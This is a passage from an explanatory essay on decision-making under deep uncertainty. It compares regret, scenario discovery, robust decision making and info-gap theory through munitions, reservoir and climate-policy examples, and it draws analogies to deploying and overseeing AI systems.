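| Mostly laser-guided | 60 (35) | 75 (0) | 60 (20) | 48 (2) |

If two wars break out at once, the mixed stockpile has zero regret because no other stockpile on the list does better, but it still destroys only half the targets. If the air force needs to destroy 70% of them, every stockpile fails in that future, and the planners should look for a new option or give up on being able to fight two wars at once. In the short war without jamming, the mixed stockpile has a regret of 10 but comfortably meets the 70% standard.

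Regret therefore helps planners choose among the available plans, while a fixed standard can show that none of them is good enough. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system usually needs both, since a system can be better than the people it would replace without being good enough, and vice versa.

### Finding the conditions of failure

Suppose an AI controller operates the gates of a reservoir. It decides how much water to release before and during a storm, and it fails if the town downstream floods. Analysts run it in 1,000 futures that differ in rainfall, starting water level, forecast error and so on, and it fails in 200 of them. (The example and all its figures are invented.)

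The engineer on duty can't do much with a list of 200 failures, so scenario discovery searches for a short description of them. Here it finds a rule with two conditions: the reservoir is more than 85% full when the storm arrives, and at least 20% more rain falls than forecast. The rule picks out 180 futures, and the controller fails in 150 of them.

Coverage = failures the rule picks out ÷ all failures = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

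Density = failures the rule picks out ÷ all futures it picks out = 150 ÷ 180 ≈ 83%

People who work in machine learning will recognise these as recall and precision, as the teaching notes *Scenario discovery* point out.

Suppose the engineer switches the controller off and hands the gates to human staff whenever both conditions hold. Because coverage is 75%, she prevents at most three quarters of the controller's failures. The other 50 floods happen while it is still running. Because density is 83%, five in six of her interventions are in futures where the controller would have failed. In the other 30 futures where she intervenes, it would have worked. When the conditions do not hold, the controller fails in 50 of 820 futures, or about 6%, compared with 20% overall.

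She could raise coverage to 100% by never using the controller, but density would then drop to 20%, and the rule would not help her decide when to use the controller.

A common way to find such rules is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, for example the futures with the emptiest reservoirs. At each step it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. As the box shrinks, density tends to rise and coverage falls, and the analyst decides where to stop.

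If she goes too far, the rule becomes hard to use. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package for this kind of analysis, reports a run on 882 futures, 89 of them cases of interest. The box contained 45 futures, all cases of interest, so its density was 100%. But its coverage was only 51%, and it needed six conditions, which is a lot for someone on a night shift to watch.

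For the reservoir, the analysts could drop the rainfall condition or add one about the ground upstream. To compare the resulting rules, they need to know how well the staff would do. Suppose the town floods in 15% of futures when the staff are in charge, whether or not the conditions hold.

| Staff take over when | Futures picked out | Controller failures among them | Coverage | Density | Total floods after handover |
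|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reservoir is over 85% full | 400 | 190 | 95% | 47.5% | 70 |
| It is also raining at least 20% more than forecast | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% | 77 |
| The ground is also soaked already | 120 | 114 | 57% | 95% | 104 |

The controller alone would flood the town in 200 futures and the staff alone in 150, so all three rules improve on both. The rule with the fewest floods has the lowest density, 47.5%. Handing over to the staff under that rule still helps because they fail in only 15% of the same futures. If the staff also failed in 83% of the storms that meet the two-condition rule, switching the controller off under that rule would not reduce flooding, however high its coverage and density were.

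The simplest rule also lets the engineer act on the water level, which she can read before the storm begins. She learns how wrong the forecast was only while the rain is falling, when it may be too late to open the gates. *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods for deep uncertainty for real reservoir decisions like this, which operators have to make within days or even hours. But the simplest rule calls the staff out in 400 futures instead of 180 and prevents only seven more floods. A town that finds this too expensive could reasonably prefer the two-condition rule, if the rain gauges report quickly enough.

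Coverage and density are also subject to the optimizer's curse, because the algorithm selects the rule that best fits these particular 1,000 futures. The analysts can correct for this by measuring the rule again on 1,000 new futures. But more runs, like a wider horizon in info-gap theory, won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include, such as a broken water gauge.

### Comparing trade-offs and revising the plan

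Probabilities can come in at the end. Let p be the probability that a storm meets both conditions of the two-condition rule. The controller's overall failure rate is then about

0.83p + 0.06(1 − p)

and the staff's is 0.15. The two are equal when p is about 11.5%. An engineer who puts p at 5% and a climatologist who puts it at 10% can both support the controller without settling their argument. A hydrologist who thinks it is 20% should prefer the staff, and then the argument is worth having.

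Robalino and Lempert did something similar for climate policy. They found that combining a carbon tax with technology subsidies was better than a tax alone when two things were each at least moderately likely: that climate change would cause high damage, and that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

A better plan can make even this kind of disagreement irrelevant. If the staff take over whenever both conditions hold, the failure rate becomes about

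0.15p + 0.06(1 − p)

which is at least as low as the controller's or the staff's own rate for every value of p. The engineer, the climatologist and the hydrologist can all support it, provided that the staff notice the conditions in time. The water level and the rain gauge have become signposts, meaning conditions that people monitor after a decision, with thresholds that trigger a change of plan. The analysts would then search for futures in which the new plan fails and start again.

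Leftwich and colleagues say that the main output of robust decision making is a set of trade-off curves or other pictures that compare the options on the measures that matter to the decision maker. The analysis rarely produces a single recommendation, which will disappoint a commander who wants a number, but the comparison may be more useful to someone who has to defend the decision to people with different forecasts.

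### The munitions study

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies RDM to the stock of munitions that American aircraft carry. It puts a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generates 20-year series of military campaigns, and tests alternative purchasing strategies in many thousands of these series. Threats and funding are uncertain. Each series can contain several campaigns, so the munitions available for a later campaign depend on how many the earlier ones left.

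The researchers began with a broad range of strategies and moved on to ones that might be more robust. They then looked for scenarios that would expose the strategies' weaknesses, and examined how one candidate, Big+Deter-Mixed, performed in a moderate scenario and an extreme one.

Lempert and colleagues report a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. It depended on both the share of each type of weapon in the stockpile and the rules for replenishing stocks after each campaign. These rules make the plan adaptive, because what the air force buys next depends on what it has just used.

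The rules matter because two air forces with the same target can enter a war with very different stocks. Suppose each wants to hold 1,000 missiles, a campaign uses up 600, and the factory can deliver 200 a year. One air force reorders at once and has 800 missiles two years later, when a second war starts. The other waits two years for a budget review and still has 400. The delays can be longer in practice. AP (2026) reported in May that American contractors would need at least three years to replenish three weapons that the United States had used heavily in the Iran war: Tomahawk cruise missiles and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors. None of these is air-launched, but the problem is the same.

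An organisation could make a similar mistake by testing only the first version of an AI system before release. The system's performance over several years may depend just as much on the rules for retraining or withdrawing it after something goes wrong.

The munitions study was a proof of concept, and it also discusses how RDM might fit into the Defense Department's planning and what difficulties it would meet there. Such a study can show that analysts are able to use the method on a real purchasing problem. It can also reveal something that planners would miss if they compared only lists of munitions to buy, as it did with the replenishment rules. Simulated campaigns cannot show whether the robust stockpile would serve the country better than the one the usual process would have bought.

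The difficulties are partly practical. When RAND experts and Air Force staff met to frame a planning problem with RDM, participants worried about whether suitable models existed, how faithful they were, and whether the Air Force had enough people with the right skills. Leftwich and colleagues recommend starting with a mostly qualitative trial of 8 to 12 months. The trial would not need models of emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence, and those models may not exist. Without a simulator, planners can still list the uncertainties and debate which combination would make the plan fail, but they cannot calculate coverage or density, so they cannot measure how many failures their list has missed.

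### Hidden probabilities

RDM researchers are often reluctant to say which plan people should choose once the analysis is done. But Lempert has written that robustness and satisficing are particularly appropriate criteria under deep uncertainty. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the Oxford philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad argue that experience cannot yet show whether he is right. People have used RDM for policies whose effects lie decades ahead, so nobody knows how well those decisions turned out. An AI system that makes decisions every day would produce evidence much sooner.

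The basic case for robustness is that the best policy under a planner's best-guess probabilities can be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities, but still advises people to make their best guess and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find it more natural to picture all the probability distributions that fit the evidence as a committee. Broome's planner follows one member, while a planner who applies maximin to expected values judges each option by the member most pessimistic about it. A planner who wants robustness considers how much of the committee finds a policy acceptable.

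To say that a policy does well according to most of the committee, the planner needs a way to weigh its members, and the weights look like probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance of a flood at 10%, 20% and 60%, and the planner thinks each is equally likely to be right. She is then committed to a chance of 30%, the average of the three. She might as well have started with that figure and maximized expected utility, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

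Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the planner's weights are probabilities only if exactly one member of the committee is right. Many philosophers who work on imprecise probability deny that exactly one is. They hold that when evidence is poor, the correct response is the whole set of distributions, and even an ideal reasoner would not settle on one. A parliament can likewise give each member one vote without anyone assuming that only one member is right.

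They are not sure this will persuade people, and it is a rather poor fit for RDM as researchers usually practise it. RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests there is a correct set of probabilities to know. Most RDM studies also count futures instead of probability distributions, and exactly one future will come true. The reservoir controller succeeds in 800 of 1,000 futures. A planner who therefore scores it at 80% is doing the same calculation as one who considers all the futures equally likely, values success at 1 and failure at 0, and works out the expected value.

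The objection seems correct when analysts use the count to rank plans. It would also apply to a deployment gate that required an AI system to succeed in, say, 90% of futures. The developer of the reservoir controller could meet that requirement by adding 1,000 days of light drizzle to the test, which would bring the score to 1,800 out of 2,000 without making the town any safer.

Scenario discovery depends less on the assumption that all sampled futures are equally likely. In the model, the controller does badly when the reservoir is full and the storm is underestimated, however rare such storms are. The summary figures are more sensitive to the assumption. If futures that meet both conditions are half as likely, relative to the others, as their share of the sample suggests, the rule's coverage falls from 75% to 60%. The comparison with the staff doesn't assume a value for p, but it still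 treats the futures within each group as equally likely. A gate that specifies the conditions under which a system must not run therefore depends on fewer hidden assumptions than one that sets a pass mark.

### Good enough or best most often

People who value robustness need not settle for an acceptable result, because they can still optimize. Martin Starr's domain criterion, which RDM researchers cite as an inspiration, does this by selecting the option that is best according to the largest share of probability distributions. Applied to the four futures in the munitions table, the same idea favours the satellite-guided stockpile, which is best in two futures, while the others are best in one each. A robust satisficer who needs to destroy 70% of the targets would instead choose the mixed stockpile, which meets that standard in three futures, compared with two for the satellite-guided stockpile.

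Herbert Simon, the economist who made satisficing famous, justified it on the grounds that searching takes effort. A person looking for a flat, for example, may sensibly take the first one that meets her needs. This reason does not apply to the final choice in RDM, where the analysts have already compared the plans and picking the best would take no extra effort. Another worry is that a satisficer might choose a plan that is worse than another in every respect, because both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that robust acceptability can be necessary for choosing a plan without being sufficient, so the planner can still reject the inferior one.

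Their main defence of robust satisficing comes from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins an ordinary election. But if someone splits it into two versions, one with larger subsidies, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version will also accept the other, so splitting the policy does little harm to its chances.

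The argument seems especially strong for optimizing AI. Mogensen and Thorstad note that people can divide a policy into variants almost without limit, and a planning program may do so automatically, producing hundreds of versions of one good idea. If the program's users count how many futures each plan is best in, the versions will split the futures in which that idea does best, and an inferior plan with no similar versions could win.

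The defence works only if the standard stays fixed when the list of options changes, and a standard based on regret does not. In the munitions table, suppose the planners accept a regret of up to 10. The mixed stockpile is then acceptable in all four futures and the satellite-guided one in three. Suppose a manufacturer then offers a new missile that would destroy 100% of the targets in the short war and 90% in the long one, but only 20% in each of the other two futures. This raises the best achievable result in the short and long wars, so the mixed stockpile's regret there rises to 15. The mixed stockpile and the new missile are now each acceptable in two futures, while the satellite-guided stockpile is still acceptable in three. The planners would switch from the mixed to the satellite-guided stockpile because of a missile they are not going to buy. With a fixed standard of 70% of targets,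 they would still have chosen the mixed stockpile.

For this reason Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, although RDM researchers usually define an acceptable result by regret. They add that a catastrophe is not acceptable just because it was unavoidable. If runaway climate change made the Earth uninhabitable whatever we did, the best available policy would still have zero regret. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret by arguing that decision makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives.

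For AI, the two measures seem to suit different decisions. A fixed standard is better for judging whether a level of flooding is tolerable, particularly when the worst outcomes are irreversible. But the engineer deciding whether to switch the controller off needs to know whether the staff would do better, and regret measures that. The number of options matters less here because during a storm she has only two.

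Mogensen and Thorstad do not consider the case for satisficing complete. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but other voting methods need no threshold at all, and one of those may be better than approval voting. Satisficing is easiest to defend where a standard already exists for independent reasons, such as a legal limit on flood risk. If planners have to invent the threshold themselves, they should check whether a slightly different one would change the choice. In the munitions table, raising the standard from 70% to 76% would leave the mixed stockpile acceptable in one future and the satellite-guided stockpile acceptable in two.

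## Climate thresholds: optimal and robust policies compared

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions too fast uses money that could have been spent elsewhere, but cutting them too slowly may let warming trigger an abrupt, irreversible change. One possible change is a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north towards Europe. Scientists do not know how much carbon dioxide would stop it, and in some models warming hardly affects it. Economists nevertheless have programs that calculate the best path for emissions, so climate policy is a good case for comparing an optimizer with robust decision making (RDM) and info-gap theory.

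### A peak beside a cliff

An invented example shows how an optimal policy can be fragile. Suppose the world gains $1 billion a year for every part per million of carbon dioxide it allows above 450, up to a limit of 550, but loses $100 billion a year if it crosses a climate threshold. The best estimate of the threshold is 500. A planner who trusts this estimate lets the concentration rise to 500 and expects to gain $50 billion a year. If the threshold is actually 495, she loses a net $50 billion a year. A planner who stops at 480 gains only $30 billion a year, but she keeps that gain as long as the threshold is no lower than 480.

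An optimizer will also leave a margin if someone gives it probabilities for the threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 490 and 510. Each extra part per million above 490 then brings in $1 billion but adds five percentage points to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion, so the best policy is to stop at 490. If the range is 480 to 520, the best policy is to stop at 480. The margin therefore depends on the assumed range, and a planner who assumed the narrower one will cross a threshold that is actually at 485.

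McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses*, describe choosing the policy with the highest expected result as "dancing on the top of a needle", because small errors in its assumptions can make the results much worse. A policy that works under a wider range of assumptions does slightly worse if the original assumptions are right, but much better if they are a bit wrong.

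### Three decision rules in one climate model

To see how much this matters for emissions, McInerney and colleagues altered DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. DICE searches for the path of emission cuts that maximizes total well-being over time, and it gives future well-being less weight than present well-being. The public version used a single value for each input. The researchers added a possible shutdown of the Atlantic circulation and varied four factors:

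- climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide;
- the speed at which the economy's emissions per dollar of output change;
- the damage from a shutdown, which averages 1.5% of world output but could be much higher;
- whether the circulation responds to warming at all, which they treated as a coin toss.

They used 11 values for each of the first three factors and two for the last, which gives 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 equally likely futures. Then they optimized the emissions path under three different rules. If W is the well-being that a path produces in a given future, the rules are:

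Expected utility: maximize the average of W over all futures

Limited degree of confidence: maximize β × (average W) + (1 − β) × (average W in the worst 1% of futures)

Safety first: maximize average W, provided that the average in the worst 1% stays above a chosen floor

In the second rule, β is the planner's confidence in her probabilities. At β = 1 she maximizes expected utility, and at β = 0 she considers only the average over the worst 1% of futures, which is about 27 of them. The researchers used this average instead of the single worst future because the worst future tends to get worse as the sample grows. A rule based only on the worst future would also leave out the second worst, which might need a different remedy.

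Both cautious rules still use the best-estimate probabilities to identify the worst 1% of futures, so they are a compromise between ordinary optimization and methods that avoid probabilities. The model, futures and probabilities stay the same and only the decision rule changes, which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

### What the robust policy costs

With a single value for each input, the optimal policy in DICE cut emissions by 15% in 2015 and by about 60% in 2150. Adding the threshold did not change this path, because the optimal policy never crossed the threshold in the period the model covered. Adding uncertainty about the four factors raised the optimal cut by only a few percentage points by 2100. Under the expected-utility rule, the possible collapse of an ocean current therefore had almost no effect on near-term policy.

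With the same description of the threshold, an earlier version of DICE recommended larger emissions cuts than the newer one, to avoid or delay the shutdown. McInerney and colleagues attribute the change to the newer version's lower baseline concentrations of carbon dioxide, which resulted from revisions to the utility function, the discount rate and the carbon intensity of the economy. An official who followed the optimal policy would therefore have changed her response to the threshold without any new evidence about the Atlantic.

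A planner with no confidence in her probabilities cuts emissions much faster than one who maximizes expected utility. She cuts them by more than 20% in 2015, about 80% in 2100 and 100% around 2135, while the expected-utility path reaches only about 40% in 2100.

The faster cuts lower average well-being surprisingly little. The researchers rescaled well-being so that 0 and 100 are the worst and best results of doing nothing. On this scale, all the policies on their trade-off curve average between 86 and 89. Their scores in the worst 1% of futures vary much more, from 45 to 65. A planner who gives the worst cases just 20% of the weight scores about 62 in them.

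Beyond that point the curve drops sharply, and the planner must give up a lot of average well-being for a little more protection. McInerney and colleagues suggest that she might prefer a policy at the top of this drop. They also found that their two cautious rules trace the same curve, so a planner who can't easily express her confidence as a number could set a floor instead and get nearly the same emissions path.

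Whether the trade is worthwhile still depends on the probability of disaster. In an invented example, a robust policy scores two points lower than the optimal one in ordinary futures and 20 points higher in disastrous ones. Its average score is higher if the chance of disaster is above about 9%. An expert who puts that chance at 5% would recommend the optimal policy, and one who puts it at 15% would recommend the robust policy, although they agree about everything else. Someone who does not know which expert to believe may reasonably accept the two-point loss in ordinary futures as insurance against disaster.

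The expected-utility policy did best at low values of climate sensitivity and worst at high ones, and its performance fell more steeply than that of the other policies as sensitivity rose. A slight error in the expected sensitivity does little harm, but the policy does badly if the climate is much more sensitive than expected. The danger in this model comes from misjudging how likely extreme values are.

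Climate sensitivity also dominates the worst cases, whether or not the circulation shuts down. Each of its 11 values appears in 242 futures, so the worst 27 futures probably all share the highest value. Much of the case for the robust policy may therefore depend on that one value. McInerney and colleagues add that their four factors are a small subset of the relevant uncertainties and that their model leaves out technologies for capturing carbon. They also note that other thresholds, such as the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, might come much earlier. They do not say which decision rule to use.

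Lempert and Collins (2007) studied a lake that can suddenly turn foul if pollution passes an unknown level. They found robust strategies preferable to the optimal one when the possible damage was catastrophic, its probability was deeply uncertain, and the decision makers had a rich enough set of options to find a robust one. The last condition is easy to overlook in decisions about AI. An organisation that considers only full deployment or none may have no robust option, but it may have several if it can also limit the system to certain tasks or hours.

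### When it pays to learn more

In another version of the study, the planner learns in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming. This hardly changes her policy if she maximizes expected utility, because she was not very concerned about the circulation. It also hardly changes her policy if she has zero confidence, because high climate sensitivity would still produce terrible futures, so she wants deep emissions cuts whatever she learns about the ocean.

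A planner between these extremes maximizes average well-being but requires a floor of 55 for the worst cases. Learning whether the circulation is sensitive changes her policy a lot. If it is, she cuts emissions faster, and if not, she eases the cuts. McInerney and colleagues estimate that this information is worth roughly $12 trillion to her, or about 20% of world output in 2005.

Lempert warns in his 2025 chapter that seeking better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. But the DICE result suggests that a prediction can be extremely valuable to someone whose plan can change in response. Likewise, a company gains nothing from an audit of an AI system if it would deploy the system, or refuse to, whatever the auditors found.

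### RDM and info-gap theory on the same problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied both methods to the question of how fast to cut emissions when warming may trigger an abrupt change and people may learn about it later. A draft of the study, which the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, compared four strategies across the same 2,662 futures. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

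Hall and colleagues note that both methods represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies that do not depend much on which future comes true. The methods differ in the order of the analysis, how they treat losses and gains, and how they use imprecise information about probabilities. A smaller, invented example comparing two climate policies shows how such differences can change a recommendation. Regret is in brackets.

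| Climate sensitivity | Score of modest cuts | Score of deep cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 95 (0) | 84 (11) |
| 3°C (best estimate) | 85 (0) | 80 (5) |
| 6°C | 70 (4) | 74 (0) |
| 9°C | 55 (13) | 68 (0) |

The scores change at a steady rate between these values. Suppose an info-gap analyst requires a score of at least 70. Modest cuts meet this requirement up to a sensitivity of 6°C, and deep cuts meet it up to 8°C. Their robustness is therefore three and five degrees respectively, so she prefers deep cuts.

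In an RDM analysis, the parties might say that a policy fails when its regret is above 4. Modest cuts then fail if climate sensitivity is above 6°C, and deep cuts fail if it is below about 3.3°C. Deep cuts therefore fail even if the best estimate of sensitivity is right, because the world spends more on them than it needs to. Parties who think sensitivity is likely to be below 3.3°C and unlikely to be above 6°C would choose modest cuts.

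Regret counts a missed gain as a failure. Info-gap robustness ignores missed gains as long as the result is acceptable, and a separate measure, opportuneness, covers them. Modest cuts reach a windfall score of 90 if climate sensitivity is one degree lower than estimated, but deep cuts reach it only if sensitivity is five degrees lower, which would mean that carbon dioxide cools the planet. An info-gap analyst who looks at both measures sees much the same trade-off as the RDM analyst, but has to decide how to weigh the measures against each other.

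If the RDM analyst used the fixed standard of 70 instead of regret, she would find, as the info-gap analyst does, that modest cuts fail above 6°C and deep cuts fail above 8°C. In this example, the choice between regret and a fixed standard matters more than the choice between RDM and info-gap.

The order of analysis matters because only the info-gap analyst needs a best estimate before she can calculate anything. The estimate doesn't affect the ranking in the table. If the estimate rose from 3°C to 5°C, modest cuts would still fail above 6°C and deep cuts above 8°C, so deep cuts would still be more robust. The estimate matters much more when a policy can fail both above and below it, or in several separate ranges.

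### Safety near a bad estimate

Sniedovich's main objection to info-gap theory is that it relies on a best estimate, although it is meant for severe uncertainty, in which that estimate may be little better than a guess. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he argues that a calculation centred on a guess cannot give reliable results, and calls the theory "voodoo". He compares it to testing an economic policy on a small patch of the Australian desert and concluding that it will work across the whole continent.

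Suppose an uncertain factor can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 50. Plan A fails only if the factor is between 52 and 54. Plan B fails if it is below 40 or above 60. A's robustness is 2 and B's is 10, so an info-gap analyst chooses B, although A works over 98% of the range and B over only 20%. If the estimate were 80, A's robustness would be 26 and B's would be zero.

Neural networks make this kind of failure quite plausible, since one altered pixel can mislead a network that copes with many larger changes.

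Ben-Haim replies that the theory is not local because it uses a family of regions around the estimate, not a single one. The family usually grows without limit, and the analyst does not have to say which region contains the truth. Ben-Haim accepts that a different estimate will usually change the decision, but he says this does not mean the analyst assumes the estimate is right.

The reply is correct about the family of regions but does not remove the problem. The robustness calculation stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond it affects the result. In the example above, the analyst gives A no credit for working from 54 to 100. But the guarantee within the horizon holds even if the estimate was poor. If B's horizon of 10 covers every value that anyone takes seriously, its failures elsewhere do not matter. Sniedovich's objection is serious when the horizon is small compared with the plausible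 range, which is likely when uncertainty is severe.

One remedy is to assume that the estimate is informative. According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Hall and Harvey (2009) assumed in a study of flood risk that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate, and Hine and Hall (2010) assumed that the true value tends to cluster around it. Sniedovich complains that neither assumption appears in Ben-Haim's books or the draft climate study. The assumptions make the method more sensible, but they also restrict it to cases in which people know something about likelihood without knowing enough to write down probabilities.

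Many decisions about AI fit that description. A developer's best estimate of how a system will behave usually comes from tests, which are good evidence about conditions similar to the test but poor evidence about very different ones. A hospital can use info-gap robustness to work out how far its patients may differ from those in the test before the system becomes unacceptable. The method is less useful for a task that nobody has given such a system before, because there is hardly any estimate to start from.

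Ben-Haim also defends robust strategies by citing evidence that they are widespread among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition tends to eliminate those who make bad bets. This supports the idea that aiming for an acceptable result often works well. But the world will choose its emissions path only once, so it can't learn from thousands of similar choices as a foraging bird does.

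### Checking every future

Sniedovich's criticism of the climate study itself is harder to answer. The study compares four strategies across 2,662 futures, which gives only 10,648 results, few enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Anyone could look through them all and see where each strategy fails, so he could not understand why the researchers had used a local measure. He had asked one of them for the function that produced the results, and the first author replied that they came from a computer program described elsewhere. Sniedovich therefore could not check whether the local measure agreed with a full count.

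For a set this small, he seems to be right. The info-gap calculation is useful for comparing the two methods, but a planner who already has all the results loses information if she keeps only the distance to the first failure.

The 2,662 futures are a sample that people chose, so even a full count can miss failures between or beyond them. Ranking strategies by their number of failures also treats all the futures as equally likely, which was deliberate in the DICE study but would be arbitrary in many others.

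Counting also becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. With five more factors of 11 values each, the climate study would have had about 429 million futures. Analysts who can run only a sample of the futures may reasonably start near a good estimate, if they have one.

### Is info-gap theory a form of maximin?

Sniedovich's other objection is that info-gap theory is not new. He gives a proof that the theory's measure of robustness is a special case of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and of the radius of stability, which engineers have used since about 1960 to study small disturbances. Ben-Haim has insisted that his method differs from maximin.

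The proof changes what the planner chooses and what counts as her payoff. She picks a policy and a horizon, and an opponent then picks the worst value within that horizon. Her payoff is the size of the horizon if the policy still meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. With a requirement of 70, the most she can guarantee is a payoff of three with modest cuts and five with deep cuts. The maximin choice is therefore deep cuts with a horizon of five, which is also the info-gap answer.

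Ben-Haim means ordinary maximin, in which the planner already knows the horizon and her payoff is the result itself. He concludes that it is a different rule from robust satisficing because the two sometimes lead to different choices, as they did with the hospital's scheduling software.

Both arguments are valid because they concern different maximin problems. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as following maximin, by supposing that the satisficer believes in a suitable horizon. He adds that the planner herself is not free to adopt a belief just because it makes the worst result acceptable. The same algorithms can often solve both problems.

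A regulator can use ordinary maximin if they can state the worst conditions, or info-gap theory if they can state only the acceptable result, whether or not info-gap theory is really distinct from maximin.

### When the methods give the same answer

In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) worked out when info-gap theory matches Γ-minimax, an established rule for imprecise probabilities. Γ-minimax chooses the option with the smallest expected loss under the most pessimistic probability distribution in a set.

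Their example is a customs inspector who has to decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)² units, and letting an infection through costs 10 million. If a test is positive, the authorities destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. The probability that an animal is infected is very small but otherwise unknown. The info-gap analyst sets a limit on the expected cost and looks for the number of tests that meets this limit over the widest range of infection probabilities.

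| Limit on expected cost | Most robust number of tests | Highest infection probability tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

A conventional analysis that assumed an average infection probability of 0.16% also recommended ten tests, at an expected cost of about 3 million. The two analyses used different inputs, but Troffaes and Gosling point out that both made similarly pessimistic assumptions.

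They then proved that the agreement between info-gap theory and Γ-minimax is no coincidence. Let L*(h) be the smallest worst-case expected loss that any option can achieve when the horizon of uncertainty is h. The two methods choose the same options at that horizon if two conditions hold:

1. the limit on losses in the info-gap analysis equals L*(h);
2. L* starts to rise as soon as the horizon grows beyond h.

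If L* keeps rising up to h, each info-gap choice within that range is also "maximal", meaning that no other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. With an infection probability of up to 0.148%, any number of tests from one to ten is maximal. A planner who only wants to avoid clearly inferior options can therefore choose any of these, and the info-gap answer of ten follows from the limit of 3 million.

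The first condition can fail when losses jump. In one of Troffaes and Gosling's examples, the worst-case loss of option 1 is h for horizons h up to one, and 3 + h beyond that. The worst-case loss of option 2 is always one unit higher. Both options exceed a loss limit of 3 as soon as the horizon passes one, so they are equally robust, although option 1 has the smaller worst-case loss at every horizon. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would follow Γ-minimax here and choose option 1.

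Info-gap theory does better than Γ-minimax when worst-case losses are flat over a range of horizons. Suppose one option has no worst-case loss up to a horizon of one, another has none up to a horizon of two, and each has growing losses beyond its own limit. At a horizon of one, Γ-minimax rates them equally, while info-gap theory with a maximum acceptable loss of zero selects the second, which is clearly safer.

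Abrupt climate change could produce jumps of the first kind. If worst-case losses jump when the horizon first includes a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, policies with quite different costs may appear equally robust. An analyst can easily avoid treating them as equivalent by checking how much each policy loses before the jump, but the difference would not be visible if a computer reported only the robustness figure.

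The theorem gives info-gap theory a respectable foundation and supports Sniedovich's view that the theory is closely related to maximin. It does not settle his complaint about bad estimates, because Γ-minimax also considers only the distributions within the chosen horizon. If the true distribution lies far outside it, the two methods can agree and both be wrong. The herd is a fairly easy case in this respect, because the horizon starts at zero infection and errors can go in only one direction.

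### More models and more objectives

A local measure of robustness can lead to more cautious plans than a global one. *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* (2016) compared info-gap theory, which is local, with a global method in a case resembling part of Sussex, in southern England. Under the info-gap plans, the water company would spend more on protection, because the info-gap method put the scenarios in a more complex order and applied a stricter test of robustness. A planner therefore cannot assume that info-gap theory will always be the more permissive of the two.

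Newer climate research goes beyond the four factors in the DICE studies by varying projections of population and economic growth, the size and timing of climate damage, and how the climate responds. Some researchers have also stopped scoring policies on total welfare alone, because optimizing for one objective can produce too narrow a range of policies even when the optimizer explores many futures. They add objectives such as reducing inequality, and keep several policies that balance the objectives differently.

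Both methods can handle several objectives. Ben-Haim explains that analysts can calculate robustness for each requirement and then combine the results. For example, if a policy meets its welfare requirement when the estimate of climate sensitivity is off by up to five degrees, but meets its limit on inequality only when the estimate is off by up to two, it meets both only up to two degrees. A single welfare score would not show that the policy is less robust on inequality, and an AI optimizing only that score would not try to stay within the inequality limit.

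Using more models makes it harder for a policy to look good because of a quirk in one of them, as may have happened when a new version of DICE made the threshold irrelevant. The answer is not necessarily more certain, though, since the models may share the same mistake.

### One verdict or several

A regulator who must approve or reject an AI system would like a single test. Hall and colleagues wrote in their draft that neither RDM nor info-gap theory strictly ranks the options, and that both summarise trade-offs to help people judge for themselves. Sniedovich replied that info-gap theory plainly does rank them, and quoted Ben-Haim's advice to choose the most robust policy. Ben-Haim's books support Sniedovich, but the ranking holds only for a given requirement and best estimate, and the parties may disagree about both.

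Ranking options by robustness also doesn't show that the top option is acceptable. Ben-Haim notes that even when the most robust option is the one most likely to succeed, its chance of success might be very small.

The regulator could try to be safe by requiring a system to pass every method's test in every plausible future. In the table of climate policies, this rule would reject both options. Modest cuts score below 70 if the climate is very sensitive, and the regret from deep cuts is too high if it is not. The world must still follow some policy, and the rule would not help anyone choose one. If the regulator rejects an AI system, people will usually keep their current procedure, which might fail the same test.

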